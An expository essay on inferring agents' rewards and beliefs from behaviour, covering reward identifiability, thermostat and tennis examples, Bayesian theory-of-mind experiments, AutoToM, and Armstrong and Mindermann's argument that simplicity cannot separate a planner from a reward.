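Some anchors are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each chapter whether to continue. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so it is reasonable to set the reward for quitting to zero.

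A bad anchor can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an analyst knows Greta's beliefs and assumes that setting the dial to 20 has a reward of zero whether the flat is cold or comfortable. This is wrong, because a cold flat is unpleasant at any setting. Suppose also that there is no too-hot state, the discount factor is 0.9, and a comfortable flat stays comfortable at either setting. If Greta chooses 20 on 88% of comfortable evenings, the equations imply that a cold flat is worth 4.3 more to her than a comfortable one, and that turning the dial to 30 in a cold flat has a reward of 3.6. The analyst would conclude that she likes being cold because it lets her turn up the heating. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly. But if a new boiler made 30 certain to work, the analyst would use them to predict that she chooses 30 less often, on 83% of cold evenings instead of 88%.

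The method that worked for the damaged robot restricts the reward differently, by assuming it depends only on the state. For Greta this means $t$ is zero, so the analyst correctly infers that she values comfort at 5. The method's guarantee requires actions to have deterministic outcomes, and it doesn't cover people like Hugo, who care about the action itself.

### Watching the agent in two environments

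An analyst who can change what the actions do needs fewer assumptions about what the agent wants. Suppose Greta learns that, with her boiler, the dial makes no difference to comfort, and she then chooses 30 on half of cold evenings. Then $t$ must be zero. Later she moves to a flat where choosing 30 raises the chance of comfort by 0.6, and she knows it. If she now chooses 30 on 95% of cold evenings, $0.6w$ is about 3, so comfort is worth about 5 to her.

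Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version in 2021. If the agent has the same reward in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, the analyst can identify the reward up to a constant. Reward shaping explains the condition. A wrong reward survives in the first environment if it differs from the true one by a shaping term with some function $h_1$, and in the second if it differs by a shaping term with some $h_2$. To survive in both, it needs

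$$\gamma\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)h_1(s')-h_1(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)h_2(s')-h_2(s)$$

for every state and action. With three states and two actions, this gives six equations for the six unknown values of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Setting all six values to the same constant always solves them, and the environments differ enough when there are no other solutions.

With finite data, a small difference between environments may not be enough to estimate the value of comfort accurately. If choosing 30 raised the chance of comfort by 0.40 in one flat and 0.45 in the other, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the measured log odds would shift the estimate by 2. If the increases were 0 and 0.6, the same error would shift it by only 0.17.

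The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct in both environments. Suppose nobody explains either boiler to Greta, so she keeps her old belief and chooses 30 on 88% of cold evenings in both flats. An analyst who thinks Greta knows how both boilers work sees that her choices don't depend on what the dial does, and infers that comfort is worth nothing to her and the dial is worth 2. A second environment therefore helps to identify the objective only if the analyst knows what the agent believes about that environment.

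### Asking people what they expect

Charles Manski argued in "Measuring Expectations" (2004) that economists should ask people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. He reviewed surveys in which people gave a percentage chance for events in their own lives, such as losing a job, and concluded that the answers were informative enough to use. If Greta says the chance of comfort is 80% at one setting and 40% at the other, the analyst can tell her from Hugo at once.

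Her answer identifies $d$ but not how to divide the 2 between comfort and the dial. To work out the division, the analyst can survey many people and compare those who expect different things from their thermostats, as if they were one person in different environments. This works only if what people expect is unrelated to what they want, which is false if those who feel the cold most have also learned the most about boilers.

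Survey answers can also mislead. Many people round to the nearest ten, and "50%" may only mean that they don't know. They may also give an honest answer that doesn't match the knowledge they act on. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a mismatch can be, though its questions were about targets rather than probabilities. Eight players from a university tennis team chose the best spots to aim at for several kinds of serve, then hit 567 serves with those spots marked by tape.

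In 57 of 64 combinations of player, first or second serve, and target area, the marked spot was closer to the lines than the centre of the player's serves. The researchers also calculated each player's best aim from the scatter of their serves. The players' actual serves were much closer to this optimum than the spots they had chosen, so an analyst who relied on those spots would have thought the players more reckless than they were. Some players had watched others choose, which may have influenced their answers.

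### What tennis servers seem to believe

The remaining approach treats the objective as known and solves for the beliefs. It suits competitive sport, where it seems safe to assume that players want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to professionals choosing whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does.

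In a game-theoretic equilibrium, a tennis server who mixes serve directions must have the same chance of winning the game with each of them, since otherwise he would do better by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues rejected this for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they tested. They then asked what a server would have to believe for his actual mixture to make sense. Their models have 32 parameters for these beliefs and one for noise in the choice of direction, and differ in how far ahead the server plans.

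| Server and receiver | Service games won | Chance implied by his serves if he plans one point at a time | Chance implied if he plans the whole game | Estimated chance with the best directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 80% | 83% | 75% | 89% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% | 87% |
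| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% | 94% |

The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead we assume the agent plans. Murray's serves to Djokovic imply that he greatly underestimates his chances if he plans for the whole game, but that he estimates them accurately if he thinks only about the current point. On a criterion that balances fit against complexity, planning by the point scored best for four of ten pairs of elite players, planning by the single serve for three, planning by the whole game for one, and a purely descriptive model for the other two.

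The point-by-point planner estimates his overall chances about right but misjudges how the directions compare. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players' mistakes come mainly from false beliefs of this kind rather than from an inability to optimise. The best strategies they calculate are often simple. For example, Djokovic should generally hit his first serves to Nadal's backhand.

The conclusions from these models depend heavily on how little noise they contain. In the point-by-point model of Nadal serving to Federer, the noise has a scale of 0.0027. Under that model, if Nadal sent 60% of his serves in one direction and 40% in another, he would have to believe that his chances of winning the point differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. But a server might know that one direction is better and still vary his serves so that the receiver can't wait for it. Anderson and colleagues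 hold the receiver's behaviour fixed. They advise players not to adopt their recommended strategies because, they say, receivers would eventually adapt.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. A strategy that picks the best direction from noisy estimates will partly exploit chance errors in those estimates. To check for this, the researchers tested each strategy on 500 simulated sets of probabilities, but they centred these on the same estimates they had used to derive the strategy, so the results still reflect those errors.

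Other researchers doubt there is much to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to equilibrium, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier tests were too weak, because they left out serves to the body and treated each point separately. Small advantages add up over a game, so a server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises his chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

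### The same players, with an unusual objective

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, makes the opposite assumption about tennis professionals. He takes them to be perfect maximisers who know their chances, and lets them care about how they win. His players choose how much risk to take with a serve. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safe one leads to more rallies. If $p$ is the probability of winning the point and $k$ the probability of winning it through a rally, the player maximises

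$$p+(b-1)\,k,$$

where $b$ is the value of a point won in a rally and a point won outright has a value of 1. A player with $b$ above 1 serves more safely than someone who only wants to win.

The estimated $b$ was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, and the difference was statistically significant for 76 of them. It was significantly below 1 for only three. Dupuy calculates that without this preference, players' share of points won on serve would rise by 0.4 percentage points, adding about 33,000 dollars to their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

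One study attributes players' departures from the best strategy to false beliefs, and the other attributes them to an unusual objective. The studies concern different decisions, direction and risk, and both could be right. But a player who overestimates how often a risky serve misses would also serve too safely, which would look like a love of rallies in Dupuy's model. To support his reading, Dupuy quotes players about enjoyment and cites evidence that they spend about 90% of their practice time on baseline rallies. This is relevant, but it doesn't show that players know how often a risky serve misses.

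In 44 of 64 combinations, the university players studied by Sandholtz and colleagues centred their serves closer to the lines than the calculated optimum. A love of rallies should instead make players aim more safely. But these players were not professionals, and where a serve lands is only part of its risk. A better test would be to show professionals their own statistics. Those with false beliefs should then change how they serve, unlike those who enjoy rallies.

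### Estimating mistaken dynamics

Machine-learning researchers have built algorithms for this problem. Michael Herman and colleagues published an early one in "Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics" (2016). The likelihood of a record is the product, over all time steps, of

$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,r,\hat P)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The first factor covers the agent's choices, which depend on both its reward and its beliefs, and the second covers what happened as a result. Earlier methods estimated the dynamics from the second factor alone, then held them fixed while inferring the reward. Herman and colleagues estimate the reward, beliefs and dynamics together, so the agent's choices also count as evidence about the dynamics. For example, if a hiker detours around a frozen lake, there is no record of what the ice does, but her detour suggests that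 she expects it to break.

The detour would also make sense if she disliked lakes. The algorithm can't avoid this ambiguity, and depends on describing the rewards and dynamics with few enough parameters to rule out some of the alternatives. In simulations, including a task where the estimated reward had to work in a new setting, it recovered rewards and dynamics more accurately than earlier methods given the same number of demonstrations.

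In "Where Do You Think You're Going?" (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine instead began by observing people whose goals they knew. For example, a beginner steering a small boat might expect that pushing the tiller left will turn the boat left, when it actually turns the boat right. If his instructor tells him to head for a buoy on the left, he pushes the tiller left and the boat goes right. An analyst who knows about the buoy can infer that the beginner has the steering backwards, while one who doesn't would think he wanted to go right.

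The algorithm looks for one set of beliefs about the dynamics under which a person's actions are close to optimal for all the known goals. It needs several goals because one supplies too few numbers to determine those beliefs. With three states and two actions, each goal supplies three numbers and the beliefs contain 12 unknowns, so the analyst needs at least four goals unless he restricts the beliefs in some other way.

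Once the algorithm has learned a user's internal dynamics, it can help with tasks whose goals it doesn't know. When the user gives a command $a$, it infers the next state he expects and carries out the command $a'$ that comes closest to actually producing that state. For the beginner in the boat, it reverses his tiller commands. Reddy and colleagues tested this in simulations and with 12 people landing a spacecraft in a video game, and report that the correction improved their landings. The algorithm has to update its model as the user learns. If the beginner works out how a tiller behaves and the algorithm keeps reversing his commands, the boat will turn the wrong way.

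Later methods applied the idea to harder problems. Inverse rational control, which Kwon and colleagues used on simulated firefly hunters, estimates rewards and mistaken dynamics for agents who can't see the state. Ran Wei and colleagues, in "A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2023), estimate an expert's reward and internal dynamics together for simulated robots, with a prior that says how accurate the expert's internal model probably is. They found that assuming a very accurate expert made the learned policies more robust. That is useful for building robots, but it gives no evidence about whether a particular expert is mistaken. Rawat and Rust still found in 2026 that there was relatively little work on telling false beliefs from an inability to optimise. (People may also plan badly in ways that the analyst doesn't know.)

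### Predictions that survive

An analyst who can't identify the reward may still be able to predict what the agent will do. A prediction is safe if every reward that fits the data implies it. According to Rawat and Rust, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) found important classes of safe predictions, as well as others that depend on the analyst's assumptions.

Suppose the analyst knows that Greta thinks 30 raises the chance of comfort by 0.4, but doesn't know how she divides the 2 between comfort and the dial. Three possible rewards give these predictions for how often she will choose 30 on cold evenings:

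| Change, which Greta knows about | Comfort 5, dial 0 | Comfort 2.5, dial 1 | Comfort 0, dial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| A charge of 1 for choosing 30 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Comfort matters half as much to her | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| The dial has no effect on comfort | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Choosing 30 raises the chance of comfort by 0.6 | 95% | 92% | 88% |

The prediction about the charge is safe because adding a fixed amount to two rewards that differ by a shaping term leaves them differing by the same term. Predictions about removing an option are also safe, because the shaping term subtracts the same number from every remaining action. Predictions about a percentage change in one part of the reward are unsafe, because the size of the change depends on how the analyst divided the reward. Predictions about changes in what the actions do are also generally unsafe, because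 the shaping term contains the agent's old beliefs about the dynamics and no longer cancels under new ones.

An economist can predict the effect of a fixed subsidy without solving the identification problem if she knows how much a dollar is worth on the utility scale. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. Predicting what people will do when a new technology changes the results of their actions requires much stronger assumptions.

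When the analyst doesn't know the agent's beliefs either, fewer predictions are safe. Suppose decisions repeat every hour and the landlord permanently charges for setting the dial to 30. Still being cold an hour later is now worse, because the tenant may want to choose 30 and pay again. Greta thinks that choosing 30 now makes her less likely to be cold later, while Hugo knows that the setting makes no difference to that, so they respond differently to the same charge. If the landlord charges for a single hour only, the value of every later state stays the same, so the analyst can predict what both tenants will do without knowing which is which.

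## How do people infer what others see, believe and want?

A friend who saw Greta turn her thermostat to 30 would probably guess that she was cold and thought a higher setting would heat the flat faster. Psychologists call this ability to explain behaviour by what someone sees, believes and wants "theory of mind". Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) proposed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* that people do this by working backwards through a rough model of how a rational person plans. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) then used the idea in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* to infer beliefs and desires together. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes Bayesian theory of mind as the mainstream approach to modelling uncertainty in this field.

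The analyst is now an ordinary viewer, and researchers test whether a model of her reasoning predicts her answers.

### A student looking for lunch

A hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck each come on some days, but at least one is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

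In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people this scene as a short animation, with a triangle for the student. They asked viewers how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene.

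The model assumes that viewers think of the student as solving a POMDP. Let $s$ be the scene, $o$ what he sees of it, $b_0$ and $b_1$ his beliefs before and after looking, $r$ his objective and $a$ his action. For a single step, the viewer's posterior is

$$P(b_0,b_1,r,o,s\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid b_1,r)\,P(b_1\mid o,b_0)\,P(o\mid s)\,P(b_0,r,s).$$

The factors, from right to left, are the viewer's prior, what the student can see from where he stands, how he updates his belief, and how he acts on it. He sees everything in his line of sight, each step slightly lowers his utility, and he chooses actions by the softmax rule. The inverse temperature $\beta$ describes how much noise viewers expect in his choices, so the researchers fitted it to the viewers' answers.

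### One path with simple numbers

Suppose the student gets a utility of 6 from his favourite food, 3 from his second choice and 0 from his last choice. Walking round the building reduces his utility by 1, and so does walking back. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the far spot holds the truck he expects and a 20% chance that it holds the other one. Let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose the viewer starts with six equally likely explanations.

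| Favourite, then second choice | Truck he expects | Chance he goes round | Chance he turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Viewer's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean | Mexican | 77% | 88% | 60% |
| Mexican, Korean | Lebanese | 23% | 88% | 18% |
| Korean, Mexican | Mexican | 12% | 99% | 10% |
| Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 12% | 99% | 10% |
| Lebanese, Korean | Mexican | 23% | 2% | under 1% |
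| Lebanese, Korean | Lebanese | 77% | 2% | 1% |

In the first row, the student has an 80% chance of gaining 3 over the Korean truck and a 20% chance of having to walk back. Going round is therefore worth $0.8\cdot3-0.2\cdot1-1=1.2$ more to him than eating at once, so under softmax he goes round with probability 77%. Multiplying the two chances in each row and rescaling the products gives the last column.

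When he first goes round the building, the viewer can conclude only that Korean is probably not his favourite. Mexican and Lebanese are equally likely to be his favourite, at 45% each, and the two expectations are also equally likely. When he turns back, the probability that he likes Mexican best rises to 78%. The probability that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, a belief he has now given up, rises to 70%.

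The two conclusions depend on each other. If the viewer learned that he likes Korean food best, the probability that he had expected the Mexican truck would fall back to 50%, because neither expectation would explain the walk.

### How well the model predicted viewers

Baker and colleagues made 78 scenes but left out five in which the path made no sense for a rational student. Sixteen people rated the other 73, which varied in the building, the starting point, the trucks present and the path.

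In a second experiment, 176 people looked at 19 paths and worked out what the student must have seen. Three food carts stood in the north, west and east of a building, but viewers didn't know which was where. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scene he sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, and returns to eat at the north one. If the north cart had been Afghan, he would have eaten there at once or, finding it closed, not come back. If it had been Colombian, he would have gone on to the east after finding the west cart unsuitable. So the north cart must have been Burmese, and because he stopped looking after the west cart, that one must have been Afghan and closed. Viewers overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, as did the model. The researchers call these judgements about percepts,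 although people rated the probability of each arrangement of the carts.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement. Each figure is the median over 100,000 random splits of the scenes, with the models fitted to one part and tested on the other.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Percepts (cart positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
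| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second model makes the economists' assumption of rational expectations. In the worked example, a viewer who assumed that the student knew about the Lebanese truck would have to treat his walk as a mistake, and would think Korean slightly more likely to be his favourite (49%) than Mexican (44%). In the third model a detour carries no penalty, so it is much weaker evidence of what he hoped to find.

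The full model fitted beliefs least well. Small changes in the layout hardly affected what viewers thought the student wanted, but they did affect what viewers thought he had expected, so the belief judgements contained more detail for a model to match. The full model's predictions also varied three times as much for beliefs as for desires among scenes of the same type. But after allowing for the type of scene, its predictions for individual scenes had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's belief judgements. When the researchers averaged the scenes within each of seven types, the correlation rose to 0.91 for beliefs, compared with 0.97 for desires.

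### Giving in to a doughnut

The student may be wrong about the trucks, but his preferences never change. Evans and colleagues allowed preferences to change in their model of the restaurant grid. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop just before she gets there and eats a doughnut. Another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started, so her route was inefficient whichever food she preferred.

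Their explanation uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ steps away by $1+kd$. Each restaurant has an immediate value and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be pleasant now and unpleasant later. Suppose $k$ is 1, the café is worth 10, and a doughnut is worth 10 at first and −6 one step later. At the start, the café is 6 steps away and worth $10/7\approx1.43$. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away and worth $10/4-6/5=1.3$, so she sets off for the café. Three steps later, the café is worth $10/4=2.5$, but the doughnut shop on her route is one step away and worth $10/2-6/3=3$.

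Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee this reversal. A "sophisticated" agent with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

In their first experiment, 120 people saw one of these routes after two earlier episodes in which the agent had shown that it liked the café. They knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer one.

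In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained the longer one, without knowing what the agent liked or knew. The model and the participants had the same top three kinds of explanation for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and simple tastes above temptation. Some participants wrote, for instance, that Alice didn't know about the closer doughnut shop. The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of utilities. With the numbers above, Alice behaves as she does only if the café is worth between 9.1 and 12.

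The third experiment was less convincing. An agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the longer route, and the model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 participants, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. An even split in opinion could easily produce that result, and the share of people who give an answer doesn't measure how confident each of them is. Still, the result suggests that many people don't simply count visits, since counting would favour doughnuts.

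### Could viewers be taking shortcuts?

Observers might use rules such as "people want what they walk towards" instead of reasoning about how others plan. The movement-cue model tests this idea, and it predicted belief judgements almost as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78). However, its predictions fell mostly into two clusters with little variation inside each, and it did much worse on desires and percepts. It also needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 different ones in the second, whereas the full model needed only its noise parameter refitted for the new task. These results are good evidence against these particular cues, but a different set might predict people's judgements better.

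Baker and colleagues claim that viewers' conclusions about belief and desire depend on each other, not that viewers go through every combination of the two. A viewer could first estimate what the student wants by treating all initial beliefs as equally likely, and then use that estimate to infer what he expected. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a trained neural network could learn to produce such answers quickly. Correlations between final answers can't distinguish between these procedures, but measuring how long viewers take, or asking them at several points along a path, might do so.

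### Who thinks of the explanations?

In the first food-truck experiment, viewers chose among three trucks and three possible contents of a parking spot, and the researchers gave the model the same lists. The display also showed what the student could see from each point. Greta's friend gets no such help, so she has to think of the possibility that someone misunderstands thermostats before she can judge how probable it is.

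The free-form explanations that Evans and colleagues collected partly answer this objection, because few fell outside the model's categories. But the researchers sorted the explanations themselves, and people may not think of many explanations for behaviour on a grid with a handful of restaurants.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. The group, which includes Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe from the food-truck study, points out that every model so far describes how people reason about one agent in one task. None is a model of theory of mind itself, just as no single circuit diagram is a theory of electromagnetism. They propose to represent the theory as a small programming language called memo, with words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A person who meets a new situation would in effect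 write a short program for it, with as many people and layers of "Alice knows that Bob wants" as needed. Removing a feature from the language would give a simpler theory of mind, such as that of a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. The language doesn't supply the facts about trucks or thermostats that such a program needs, and deciding which facts matter is much of the difficulty.

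### Agreement with people and truth about the agent

The student is a triangle that the researchers moved around a screen, so there is no fact about what he expected to find. The correlations show that the model predicts viewers' judgements, but not that those judgements are correct. A theory of how people infer mental states should reproduce their mistakes too, so this is not a defect in the theory. The limitation matters when an analyst uses the model to find out what real people want.

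Baker and colleagues reply that walking to food is an ancient and familiar activity, which people probably plan well and expect others to plan well. Viewers' inferences may then be correct as well as rational. In other settings, people may wrongly assume that others plan well. Baker and colleagues suggest that demonstrations of human irrationality are so striking because we assume that people are rational. Evans and colleagues, who used human judgement as their standard, also say that finding an alternative standard is a priority for further work.

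A direct test would use real walkers. Researchers could ask people to rank the trucks and write down what they expect to find, film them looking for lunch, and then compare viewers' guesses with the walkers' own answers. Those answers could be wrong, as the tennis players' stated aims were, but they would at least come from the people whose beliefs and preferences the viewers were trying to infer.

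### Building the model from a story

Language models can also supply the explanations. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with Bayesian inference to answer questions about what characters in a text or video think and want. For video, a separate step first turns the scene into text. The language model then extracts what happened, lists a few possible values for each hidden quantity, and estimates each probability in the chain from scene to observation, belief and action. Bayes' rule combines these estimates.

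The program also chooses which hidden quantities to include. It starts with the few that seem necessary and the latest moment in the story, then adds quantities or earlier moments when they raise the score

$$U=-H(q)-\alpha\,|M|,$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of hidden quantities and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses, which a monkey then damages without her knowledge. She starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The program's first model contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, and it gives a 50% probability that she thinks they are fresh. This answer has an entropy of 0.693. The model's score is the negative of that entropy minus a penalty of 0.04, which gives −0.733. This is below the program's threshold, so the program adds her goal and her action. Someone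 who wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

In the first version of the study, from February 2025, AutoToM answered an average of 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, scored 63.4% on its own, and AutoToM with hand-chosen model structures scored 82.7%. AutoToM's advantage varied widely by benchmark. It scored 75.5% against GPT-4o's 44% on one with long descriptions of video and text, but beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by less than one percentage point on another. Always including beliefs and observations in the model worked well on tasks that needed them and poorly on others.

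In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models and gives confidence estimates similar to people's. Their code for AutoToM includes a test on food-truck scenes. These comparisons date from 2025, and language models have become much better since. *UserHarness* (2026), a competing system, doesn't test AutoToM with a model stronger than GPT-4o, so its results don't show how much of AutoToM's advantage remains.

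Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes produces irrelevant explanations, or gives inaccurate probabilities when several explanations are similar. They also report that the program can leave out a hidden quantity that matters, and that it has to call the language model many times for each question.

Another weakness is that the score rewards confidence rather than accuracy. In Greta's case, a model that rules out false beliefs leaves only one explanation. A model that allows for them has more hidden quantities and leaves two explanations open, so it scores lower even though it reflects the uncertainty better. Benchmarks rarely expose this problem because the story's author has fixed one correct answer to each question.

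*UserHarness* uses strict rules instead of probabilities. It prompts a language model to track what each character has observed and to assume that characters act on their beliefs rather than on facts hidden from them. A character who believes that an object meets her goal must use it, and further searching counts as a contradiction. These rules suit simple stories, but a real person who keeps looking may only be distracted or unsure.

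In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together while seeing it from different sides, and the robot doesn't know which structure the person has in mind. For each candidate structure, a language model predicts what the person would do from her viewpoint and compares the prediction with what she did. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to decide what to do and say. Unlike the viewers of the food-truck scenes, the robot can reduce its uncertainty by talking to the person.

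## What happens when the agent is not rational in the way assumed?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use an example to show that the objective an analyst infers can depend on which bias the analyst assumes. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. An analyst who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that she wanted to finish on time. One who assumes that she gives too much weight to immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing all night. A machine that tried to help her based on the second conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

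Evans and colleagues could attribute the choice of a doughnut to temptation because their model already included temptation. But nobody has a complete list of the ways people fail to get what they want, so it would be useful to infer both a person's objective and her mistakes from her behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle this. They start by describing a policy $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$ applied to a reward $R$:

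$$\pi=p(R).$$

The planner is everything that determines how an agent's objective leads to its actions, including false beliefs, bad habits and limited foresight. For example, softmax choice with correct beliefs and softmax choice with Greta's idea of how a thermostat works are different planners.

They then suppose that the analyst already knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour would add nothing. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

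For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. For example, if Ines always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee, a planner that always chooses tea fits her behaviour even if her reward is higher for coffee.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What a friend should bring her |
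|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward $R$ | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| Perverse, with reward $-R$ | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
| Rule-following, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Takes tea | It doesn't matter |

Offering Greta more drinks would not reveal her objective, because someone who maximises $R$ and someone who minimises $-R$ choose the same drink from every menu, and the rule can also be extended to cover every menu. Moving her to a second flat revealed her objective only because the analyst had already assumed how she plans.

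A machine that acts on an inferred reward can do badly if the inference is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann assess this risk using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, a machine that brings Ines tea risks a regret of 2, since she may value coffee at 1 and tea at −1. Tossing a coin between the drinks limits the expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

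### Does simplicity pick out the true pair?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

Any program that describes a fitting pair can also produce the policy, with a few extra instructions to apply the planner to the reward. So for some small constant $c_1$,

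$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1.$$

A few more instructions turn the policy into a rule-following planner $p_\pi$ with a reward of zero:

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2.$$

Together these show that the rule-following pair is at most $c_1+c_2$ bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. Two other odd pairs are about as short. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and greedily takes the highest immediate reward. The other reverses both the reward and the planner. Reversing the true pair in this way also costs only a few bits, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes what someone wants from its opposite. (The constants depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any pair short.)

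This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the odd pairs are shorter than the true one. If the true pair were the shortest and the rule-following pair were 10 bits longer, the simplicity prior would favour the true pair by 1,024 to 1. The prior would mislead the analyst badly only if the true pair were much longer than the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and give three reasons.

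Human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complicated planner also makes behaviour complicated, so the shortest program that produces the behaviour might still have to contain that planner.

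Another argument that the true pair takes longer to describe is that it contains information the behaviour lacks, such as which habits are mistakes. People disagree about this across cultures, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. But containing more information in this sense doesn't make a description longer. A program that calculates a million digits of $\pi$ contains the method for producing them, which a list of the digits lacks, yet the program is far shorter.

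Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. This suggests that a simple method is hard to find, but not that none exists, since physicists took centuries to find laws that are short once written down.

The conjecture is therefore open. Even if it is false, a few bits are a narrow margin for deciding whether Ines likes tea or hates it. A mild assumption about the planner would settle that case, for instance that people do better at getting what they want than if they tried to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this remedy, but point out that it assumes more than simplicity and that no behaviour could confirm it. Excluding the odd pairs one at a time is not enough either. If the analyst requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, a new pair can meet that requirement by following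 a rule in half of all situations and rewarding obedience to the policy in the other half.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Examples include Lewis's principle of charity and the view that the digits of a social security number are irrelevant to the value of chocolate. An analyst who adopts the latter view can attribute the digits' effect on behaviour to the planner and the rest to the reward. The result is only as good as the assumption, and the analyst needs other support for it where people disagree about what is rational.

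Evidence from inside the agent might help identify its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a full house and calls a bet from an opponent who has been betting very confidently. Only four of a kind would beat her. She may be calling to win money, or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. We could distinguish these motives if we could read her decision procedure. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from her opponent's manner and calls when the chance is low, she wants him to win.

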